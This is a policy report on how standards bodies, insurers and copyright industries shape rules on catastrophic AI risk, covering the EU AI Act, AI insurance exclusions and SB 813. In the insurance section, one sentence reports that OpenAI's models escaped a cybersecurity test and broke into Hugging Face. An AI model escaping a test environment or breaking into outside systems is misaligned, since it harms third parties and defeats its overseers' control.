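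Chip and telecom equipment makers are prominent on SC 42. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated it. Employees of Huawei, Nvidia and Fujitsu led working groups, and leaders have considerable power because they judge when a group has reached consensus. Huawei's roles make China's influence look much greater at SC 42 than at JTC 21. But chairing a committee is not the same as controlling the text of its standards, and a Huawei executive may pursue the company's interests rather than the Chinese government's.

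JTC 21's drafts and minutes are confidential, so outsiders can rarely trace a clause to a particular company. The best-documented attempt to influence a text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it at SC 42 and then became the editor for the same subject at JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees described a "big push" from American technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act.

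ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, and fixing it would delay a profitable launch. Under ISO's definition, the company could weigh the lost profit against the harm to the applicants, but the Act's definition includes only the harm.

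The push failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. Some of Microsoft's wording may have survived, but nobody has shown that any did.

The dispute delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delays so that the work would stay at the international level. This gives some support to the civil-society groups that blamed industry for the late standards, and therefore for the postponement of the high-risk duties. But the standards were also late because the committee had not dealt with fundamental rights before and had started work before legislators finished the Act.

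### ETSI and the ITU

Telecom operators, equipment makers and chip companies are strongest at ETSI, which they can join directly instead of through a national body. The Commission had planned to involve ETSI in the AI standards but dropped it from a draft request in December 2022, ActuIA reported. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions reports that the EU thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI. If so, the telecom industry lost its best route into the AI Act because the EU feared corporate influence.

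ETSI kept a supporting role. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC must take account of ETSI's work where appropriate, especially on cybersecurity and testing. In 2025 ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. These could help protect a frontier model against theft, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose full members are governments, though companies can join its technical work. Its recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, and none counts as a harmonised standard in the EU.

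| Body | Who can take part | Telecom and chip companies | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts appointed by national bodies | Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm have sent experts | Presumption of compliance once the Commission publishes the reference |
| SC 42 | Experts appointed by national bodies | Huawei has chaired it; Nvidia has led a working group | None unless CEN and CENELEC adopt a text and the Commission accepts it |
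| ETSI | Companies and other organisations directly | Strong | Advisory for the current AI standards |
| ITU | Governments, with companies as a separate class of member | Strong in technical work | None |

### Do the standards cover catastrophic risk?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten apply to high-risk AI systems and correspond to articles in Chapter III. The request does not mention general-purpose models or the Chapter V duties of their developers. The 2023 request had the same scope.

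The standards therefore don't define how a frontier developer must assess the risk of losing control of a model or of the model helping someone build a weapon. The code of practice does that for now, so companies can't use the current standards to weaken those duties, however much they dominate JTC 21.

The standards for high-risk systems have some relevance to frontier AI. A weak standard on robustness or cybersecurity could contribute to a very large accident in critical infrastructure, and a company might build a high-risk system on a frontier model. But the Act's requirements for such a system depend on its intended purpose. If a recruiter's software runs on a frontier model, the standards concern whether it ranks applicants accurately, not whether the model could help design a pathogen.

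The Commission could extend the standards work to frontier models, because Article 40 of the Act provides for requests covering the Chapter V duties "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has chosen to test the code of practice first.

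Independent experts wrote the code, but such a request would let employees of developers, cloud providers and chip makers who sit on JTC 21 draft the details themselves. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published, so the standard would eventually replace the experts' work.

Standards for frontier AI would probably take years to write. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality-management standard more than three years after the Commission's first request. At that pace, a request for frontier standards in January 2027 would produce its first result in early 2030, and the models would have changed a lot by then. The code would stay in use until the standards were ready, so companies that wanted softer duties would have to wait too.

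## Whether insurers can make AI developers safer

Insurers have a reason to care about safety that most incumbents lack, because they pay when a customer causes harm. So far they have mostly tried to avoid paying for AI losses. Even an insurer willing to cover them would have little money at stake in a very large catastrophe.

### How insurance can act as regulation

An insurer can charge more for risky behaviour, set conditions for cover, send an inspector or refuse to sell a policy. Suppose it covers 10,000 warehouses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million fire in a given year. It expects ten fires costing $10 million in total, so it must charge each owner $1,000 plus expenses. If sprinklers halve the chance of a fire, it can offer $500 off to owners who install them. It will also pay for inspections if they cost less than the claims they prevent.

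The insurer needs to know the probabilities, which it usually learns from past claims. It also needs the fires to be largely independent. If one electrical fault could burn down every warehouse on the same night, the insurer might have to pay $10 billion at once, even if its average yearly loss stayed the same. Liability insurance covers what a customer legally owes to other people, so if nobody can successfully sue a developer, the developer has little need for cover and the insurer has no leverage.

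AI is hard to insure. CSIS cites an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability outright, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what a customer is doing. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

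The losses are also correlated. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, causing thousands of identical claims. A flaw in a widely used model could cause similar claims across thousands of unrelated companies.

Liability can also be unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to settle who should pay. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident.

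### The AI exclusions

Ordinary business insurance policies have covered many AI losses because the policies did not exclude such losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove coverage for losses arising from AI.

The most important exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which it defines broadly as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already written a broader exclusion.

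| Exclusion | Policies | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Product liability | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims arising from almost any use or development of AI |

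"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. Berkley's definition of AI, which the law firm Jones Day quotes in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, also includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so, as CSIS points out, a company could lose coverage because a complaint against it mentioned AI.

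An exclusion is in effect a rule written by insurers. Licensed insurers generally have to file their policy wording with state regulators, who can object to it. Once in use, the wording affects what thousands of businesses can afford to do with AI, although no legislature has voted on it. Regulators review these filings mainly to protect policyholders and keep insurers solvent, and don't consider whether the wording will make AI safer.

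According to CSIS, the technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from coverage. More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers had filed such requests. The insurers' influence is unusually easy to establish here because regulators approve text that the insurers wrote.

An insurer that gets approval for the exclusion might not use it. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

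Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, stood to gain if insurers adopted the exclusions. One of its co-founders had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would do so immediately, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned in October that such an exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer thought it would often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by finding cover for customers, so it too has an interest in this argument, but courts will probably face the problem Studer describes.

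#### Do exclusions put pressure on developers?

Verisk's forms CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 let insurers stop covering bodily injury and damage to physical property, the harms that count as catastrophic under the American frontier laws. The Geneva Association's 2025 assessment compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and found no cover for 90 of the 112 combinations. These two harms were among the few losses that general and product liability policies still covered.

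OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months of fees, so a bank that paid $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million, even if a faulty model cost it $200 million. OpenAI and some other suppliers make an exception for intellectual property claims. A hospital or bank that lost its insurance cover would in theory demand safer models or better contract terms, but large customers often accept such caps because few companies sell frontier models. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, who can still sue the developer directly.

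AI developers have trouble buying much insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive can set money aside for claims. But unless it buys cover from an outside insurer, nobody independent has a financial reason to inspect the developer.

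A small specialist market does set conditions. Munich Re tests a customer's AI system and pays out if its performance falls below an agreed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires certification against its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. But specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and many cover businesses that use AI rather than develop it. Testudo, for instance, planned not to cover developers at first.

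*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that more insurers should set conditions for covering AI instead of excluding it. It cites cyber insurance, where lengthy questionnaires and discounts pushed companies to improve their security. But in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. A fall in successful attacks would be stronger evidence of better security than insurers' use of questionnaires.

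### What insurers asked governments for

Apart from the exclusions, insurers and brokers have asked for better data on AI losses and for government help with the largest ones. They have also resisted some rules on their own use of AI.

A July 2026 report by AIUC had 37 authors, including staff from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It called for a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's of London required its members to do for cyber risk from 2019. The database would help insurers set prices, but a developer could leave out its most embarrassing incidents. The reporting duties in Illinois do not allow this for the incidents they cover. Because two labs contributed to the report, these requests belong in the mixed category.

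Aon's Kevin Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurers' standards often act as guardrails and that AI adoption is faster where governance is robust. Aon had an interest in this argument, since it sells AI cover and reportedly arranged OpenAI's.

Insurers have mixed interests in liability law. If developers and deployers are liable for more kinds of harm, more of them will want cover, but insurers will also pay more claims, including under old policies that were not priced for AI.

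Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, has argued against compulsory insurance for AI, even though it would guarantee insurers customers. Insurers can't easily price a risk with so little claims history, and a legal duty to buy cover would put pressure on them to sell it. The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but it didn't include compulsory insurance. That matched the federation's position, though many technology companies also opposed stricter liability.

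The European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Commission did not single out insurers, and their opposition to compulsory cover cannot explain the withdrawal, because the proposal did not require such cover. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, so insurers still face some new claims there.

Insurers also use AI to set prices and handle claims. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should govern such systems and test them for bias. When the association later considered a full model law, the industry's trade bodies largely argued that existing rules were enough. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that prices life or health insurance as high-risk, so insurers benefited from the delay to its duties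 for high-risk systems. These rules concern fairness in how insurers use AI and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

AXA is a clearer case of an insurer opposing duties on frontier developers, because its head signed the July 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act. AXA has a direct interest in the Act's rules on insurance pricing, but an insurer should, if anything, want to see developers' safety assessments before deciding what to charge them.

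### Who would bear a trillion-dollar loss

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. The developer is worth $100 billion and cannot pay more than that. Its insurer has agreed to pay up to $1 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $100,000 |
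| Developer | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $899 billion | $89.9 million |
| Total | $1 trillion | $100 million |

Suppose a safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society $50 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying. But the developer would save only $5 million and the insurer $50,000. The insurer could not change the developer's mind with a discount, because its whole premium for this risk would be little more than $100,000. A $1 million inspection would not be worth the money for the insurer either.

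The same insurer would care much more about smaller accidents. A 1-in-100 chance each year of a $1 billion loss would cost it an average of $10 million a year, a hundred times as much as the trillion-dollar catastrophe. It would therefore reward safeguards against ordinary failures. Some of these, such as keeping a model out of systems it was not meant to reach, could also prevent a catastrophe, but others, such as checking a chatbot's advice on refunds, would not.

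Insurers would need to sell far larger policies to have as much at stake as the developer. A $100 billion policy would be large enough, but that is more than 300 times the coverage OpenAI reportedly had. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do, so that insurers would examine them closely. A legal minimum of $1 billion would lead to some of that scrutiny for smaller accidents, but it would not change the figures in the table.

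The example leaves out some important things. Nobody knows the real probability, and a developer's managers may care about deaths for reasons unrelated to its balance sheet. An insurer might also have sold $1 billion policies to 100 businesses that all used the same model, putting $100 billion of its money at risk. It would then have a strong reason to demand safeguards, but it could protect itself more cheaply with an exclusion.

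### A federal backstop

CSIS models its proposed backstop for catastrophic losses on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price the utilities could afford, so the Act divided the risk into layers. Each reactor operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator pays into a shared pool. The federal government provides a backstop for losses beyond both layers.

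The AIUC report sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS wants Congress to design the system now but activate it only once an incident database shows which losses private insurers cannot bear.

A shared pool would give developers a reason to watch one another. If five developers split a $30 billion pool equally, each would owe $6 billion after any one of them caused a trillion-dollar accident. If one developer had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such an accident each year, each of its rivals would face an expected cost of $600,000 a year, compared with nothing without the pool.

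But the Price-Anderson Act also caps the nuclear industry's liability. If Congress copied the cap, the developer that caused the accident would pay the first $500 million and its $6 billion share, and no more. Its expected cost would fall from $10 million a year to $650,000. With the four rivals' shares included, the whole industry's expected cost would be $3.05 million a year, less than a third of what the one developer bore before. A backstop could therefore make victims more likely to receive compensation but developers less careful.

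People take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. The AIUC report raised this concern about the federal terrorism insurance programme, which it said works in practice as a subsidy. Congress could reduce the problem by leaving developers liable for damage beyond what the pool covers, or by charging riskier developers more. Developers might take more risks as soon as they expected a rescue, though CSIS argues that an unused backstop would cost nothing.

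The nuclear comparison is also loose. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at a single site. CSIS itself points out that companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, so a single defect could cause losses in many places at once. Congress would have to decide which failures count and who certifies them. After the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug maker Merck in 2017, the company and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war. They settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute only in January 2024.

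The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think concerns about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. They may be right about ordinary commercial losses, but a market of $50 million policies is little evidence that insurers could cover losses thousands of times larger.

### Independent verification and SB 813

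CSIS's other main remedy is the independent verification organisation, a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets a safety standard. The idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 and paid for the CSIS report. A reliable verifier would let an insurer learn what it is covering without building its own testing laboratory. But it would not raise the $100,000 that the insurer has at stake in the trillion-dollar example, so somebody else would still have to want the check, or a law like Illinois's would have to require it.

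Fathom originally proposed protection from lawsuits as the incentive, which is also part of Ball's case for private governance. Under the version of SB 813 that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, certification would have protected a developer from claims for injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional. The committee's analysis, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving cars but keeps them on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee's staff also warned of a race to the bottom among private certifiers, a risk Ball acknowledges in his plan.

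The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed the protection, arguing that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed a good standard. Children's and technology-accountability groups also objected, along with three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress). Fathom and 21 individuals were the only registered supporters. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (January 2026) also listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among the opponents.

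The sponsors first weakened the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut, and later removed it. By July 2026, when a new version would have set up a state commission to write standards for AI audits, the sides had changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) listed these positions:

| Position in July 2026 | Organisations |
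|---|---|
| Support | Fathom, Alliance for Secure AI, Omidyar Network, Little Hoover Commission, Children Now, Oakland Privacy and others |
| Support if amended | Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Oppose | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association |

The consumer lawyers were no longer on the list of opponents. No insurer appeared on any of the three lists, although insurers are supposed to be among the main users of verification. They may have had no view, or may have seen little benefit in a voluntary scheme.

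The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet objected that California would add to a patchwork of state standards. The final law has no commission and gives the work to an existing agency. That fits the Chamber's complaint, but the Chamber may not have caused the change, because the committee's staff had also suggested tying the commission more closely to an existing agency.

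The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate approved it with no votes against. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how verifiers can apply and what could make them lose their status. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

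The agency will approve verifiers, not AI models, and the law sets no safety level that a model must reach. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire a verifier. Without the legal protection, developers also have less reason to volunteer. Insurers could give them a reason by offering discounts to verified companies. The law does not call on insurers to do anything, but CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner encourage them to offer these discounts.

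Other states offer developers more for getting verified. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and courts will be able to give weight to their findings. An Ohio bill would presume that a verified company was not liable for the risks its verifier had checked, unless a plaintiff could show serious misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That would give developers a good reason to seek verification, but it would also remove some of the lawsuits that make insurers and developers care about safety.

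The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has warned that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a public licence and limits on financial ties make verifiers different from rating agencies, and that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at risk. The last point is weak for catastrophes, where the insurer has little money at risk. California's law lets verifiers take market-rate fees from the companies they assess as long as payment does not depend on the result, but a verifier could still fear losing next year's contract.

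An honest verifier can also produce a weak audit. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish. Models also change quickly, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next. An insurer that kept charging a lower premium after a major update would be relying on a test of the earlier version.

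Some of these problems have practical solutions. Anthropic itself proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. A public body could then assign a verifier to each developer and require a new check after a major update. That would look more like ordinary regulation than insurance, and it would not depend on insurers paying attention to catastrophic risk.

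## Whether copyright disputes displace catastrophic-risk rules

Publishers, record companies and film studios lobby hard on AI law, but very little of that lobbying is about catastrophic risk. Copyright is therefore a good test of whether one AI issue displaces another. In Britain, the copyright dispute probably helped postpone a frontier AI bill in 2025, though ministers have since given other reasons for not introducing one. In the United States, musicians' concerns about AI helped keep states free to pass frontier laws.

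### What media companies want

Media companies want developers to ask permission before training on their work, to pay for it and to disclose what they used. Permission is the hardest part to settle. An opt-in system lets a developer train on a song only if the owner agrees, while an opt-out system allows it unless the owner has refused. Under an opt-out system, the owner must find out who is collecting material and refuse in a form that the collector's software can read. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Britain's creative industries were particularly worried about the lack of technical standards for opting out.

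Copyright holders usually get paid through licences or lawsuits. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that content providers and AI developers had made 274 commercial licensing agreements. The film studios Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. These deals and lawsuits don't necessarily slow frontier development. Anthropic kept training models after its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and publishers that depend on licence fees have a reason to want the AI developers that pay them to grow.

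Copyright owners need disclosure because a songwriter who doesn't know that a developer used a song can't refuse permission or ask for payment. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In the United States, House members introduced the TRAIN Act in January 2026. It would give copyright holders access to developers' training records through a process modelled on those for internet piracy, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

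### Would training-data disclosure help safety?

A model that has learned from detailed virology papers may be more useful to someone making a biological weapon, so a developer may filter such papers from the training data. A safety inspector would want to know whether the filter worked, whether anyone had planted harmful examples in the data, and whether test questions had leaked into it, which would make the model's test scores misleading.

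A disclosure written for copyright owners contains little of what a safety inspector needs to know. A list of the websites a developer copied lets a newspaper check for its own site, but it doesn't show which documents the developer later removed. The feedback and practice tasks that developers use to shape a model's behaviour later in training matter a great deal for safety, but copyright owners have little interest in them because much of that material belongs to the developer.

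Detailed records that a developer had to keep for record labels could also be useful to a safety regulator, if the law gave the regulator a right to see them. James Frith, a Labour MP, made a similar point in May 2025 when he suggested that transparency should be a condition of all AI development rather than a matter for copyright law.

The two purposes can also conflict. Copyright owners want a public list, since their work might be on it. But a very precise public list would help an attacker plant harmful text on pages that a developer was likely to copy. A confidential report to a regulator avoids this problem but is much less useful to copyright owners.

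### Britain's Data Bill and the missing frontier bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, Britain's new Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Later that year it consulted on copyright and named an opt-out as its preferred option. The copyright dispute then dominated debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was about neither copyright nor powerful AI models.

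Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led an attempt to amend the bill. According to the law firm BCLP, her amendment would have required AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had trained on, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, would have enforced this. The Lords backed the amendment by 287 votes to 118 in May 2025. Kidron said creators refused to "build AI for free with our work, and then rent it back".

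The House of Commons kept removing such amendments and the Lords kept putting them back. On 22 May the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs that the bill had never been meant to deal with AI or copyright. According to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), he regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided". He also accepted that an opt-out would not bring the two sides together, and promised a comprehensive set of laws instead. The Lords gave way in June. In return, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), the government had to publish an economic impact assessment within nine months.

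By then the dispute had affected the frontier bill. PYMNTS, citing the Guardian, reported that the government had planned a separate AI bill but that Kyle now favoured a comprehensive one that would include copyright. The change could delay the legislation by a year or more. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) similarly reported that the new bill would not be ready until the following summer. That year a minister also put off the timetable for an AI bill pending the copyright consultation.

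This is fairly good evidence that the copyright dispute displaced rules on catastrophic risk. Publishers and musicians would have had little to oppose in a short bill on frontier models. Once ministers attached the bill to copyright, it had to wait for two industries to settle a dispute that had just delayed another bill for weeks.

But the media industries had not asked for the frontier bill to wait, and it was already late when Kyle changed the plan. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) connects the delays to the return of the Trump administration, which made British ministers wary of rules that might diverge from American policy. It also describes the Lords as trying to turn the Data Bill into an interim AI law. The lack of an AI bill may have made the copyright dispute worse, because peers might have fought less hard over the Data Bill if they had already had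 an AI bill to amend.

Since then, ministers have explained the lack of a bill in several ways:

| Date | Minister | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Peter Kyle | Copyright should be part of the same bill |
| December 2025 | Liz Kendall | The government was more focused on specific problems, such as protecting children online |
| June 2026 | Baroness Lloyd | Existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use |
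| September 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already prevent superintelligence in Britain |
| December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds | A British law could cost the country access to the newest models |

The timing of Kendall's explanation casts doubt on the idea that copyright kept blocking the bill. She told lawmakers on 3 December 2025 that she did not expect a general AI bill in the next session (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025). The government did not publish its copyright report until three months later, so she was not simply waiting for the result. In January she and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, admitted that they had yet to find workable ways for developers to disclose training data or for copyright owners to opt out (Pinsent Masons, *'Workable' AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy 'reset'*).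 The March report then postponed copyright reform too.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills but mentioned no plans for copyright or frontier AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). If copyright had taken the frontier bill's place, the speech should have included a copyright bill.

Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked in a Lords debate that June why the government had abandoned its promise. Baroness Lloyd replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own industries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She did not blame copyright. Her answer also does little to explain the change, because AI had just as many uses in 2024, when the government promised the bill.

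In the same debate, Lord Black, chairman of the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, called for new laws to protect both public safety and intellectual property. At least one incumbent industry's leader therefore wanted both. But he gave detailed proposals only for competition and copyright, such as making developers identify the software that copies publishers' pages, so his support for safety law may have been little more than a gesture.

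#### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

Narayan, the AI minister, told the Labour Party conference in September 2026 that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this claim in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, and John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training, and the infringement is unlikely to be a crime.

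Copyright would be a poor safety rule even if Narayan were right. A developer with enough money can license its data and lawfully train a dangerous model. Or it can train abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. People in Britain can still use models trained elsewhere, and those models can cause harm there.

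A minister cited a law that protects one industry's property to argue that a catastrophic-risk law was unnecessary. One law displaced the other even though the two were not competing for parliamentary time. No evidence suggests that publishers encouraged him to make this argument.

#### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, the government has not published a frontier AI bill or set a date for one. Much of the government organisation behind the original promise is also gone, because Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the technology department in July, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

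On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, none of them about copyright. The gaps included the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release.

At the end of November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. According to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), he set out principles including transparency and independent verification but did not commit to a new law. A week later Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that no country could pass an AI law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). If that is the government's real objection, settling the copyright dispute would not bring the bill back.

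Britain may get some powers over frontier AI by another route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

In 2025, the copyright dispute probably delayed the frontier AI bill by about a year, because ministers chose to combine the two subjects. The dispute does not explain why there is still no bill. Even the 2025 delay might have happened without it, since the government was already worried about diverging from the United States.

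### Music and the collapse of the moratorium deal

In the United States, a dispute over artists' rights helped states that wanted frontier AI laws. Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitation, in March 2024. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the ten-year moratorium would override it. In May 2025 she published an article on protecting musicians from AI, and she cited the ELVIS Act when she spoke against the moratorium alongside Democrats.

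Blackburn was not trying to save frontier AI laws. In June she suggested a two-year moratorium that would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, as well as laws on children's online safety, Axios (2025) reported. The exemption for existing laws would have protected Nashville's musicians but not SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which had not yet passed. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator behind the moratorium, told Privacy Daily (2025) that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act anyway.

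On 29 June the two senators agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, but not for laws on catastrophic risk. If the deal had become law, the moratorium would have lasted until 2030, well after the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois were due to start.

The music industry had its own reason to dislike the deal, because the exemptions looked unreliable. A state law could lose its protection if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI thought the text would probably fail to protect recording artists, despite its drafters' intentions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also said the ELVIS Act was still at risk.

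Blackburn withdrew from the deal late the next day. She called its language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children online than a federal bill she supported, according to News From The States. Time (2025) also reported that the loudest critics came from the child-safety movement. But Blackburn still raised musicians' concerns. Her statement, quoted by the Washington Examiner, warned that technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". In the Senate the next morning, she complained that states had acted while Congress had failed to pass the No Fakes Act, a bill against unauthorised AI copies of people, IAPP reported.

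The music industry therefore helps explain why Blackburn fought the moratorium and why the deal contained the exemptions it did. Child safety better explains why she abandoned the deal. The Senate then passed her amendment to remove the moratorium by 99 to 1, but that vote doesn't show whether it would have accepted the deal if she had kept to it.

The episode supports the view that other issues can bring useful allies to the cause of catastrophic-risk rules. But safety advocates might have lost those allies in this case if the exemption for musicians and children had been better drafted.

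### Performers and the state frontier laws

Performers supported frontier rules more directly in California, where the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 even though the bill did not address actors' pay or AI copies of actors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on such copies in September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

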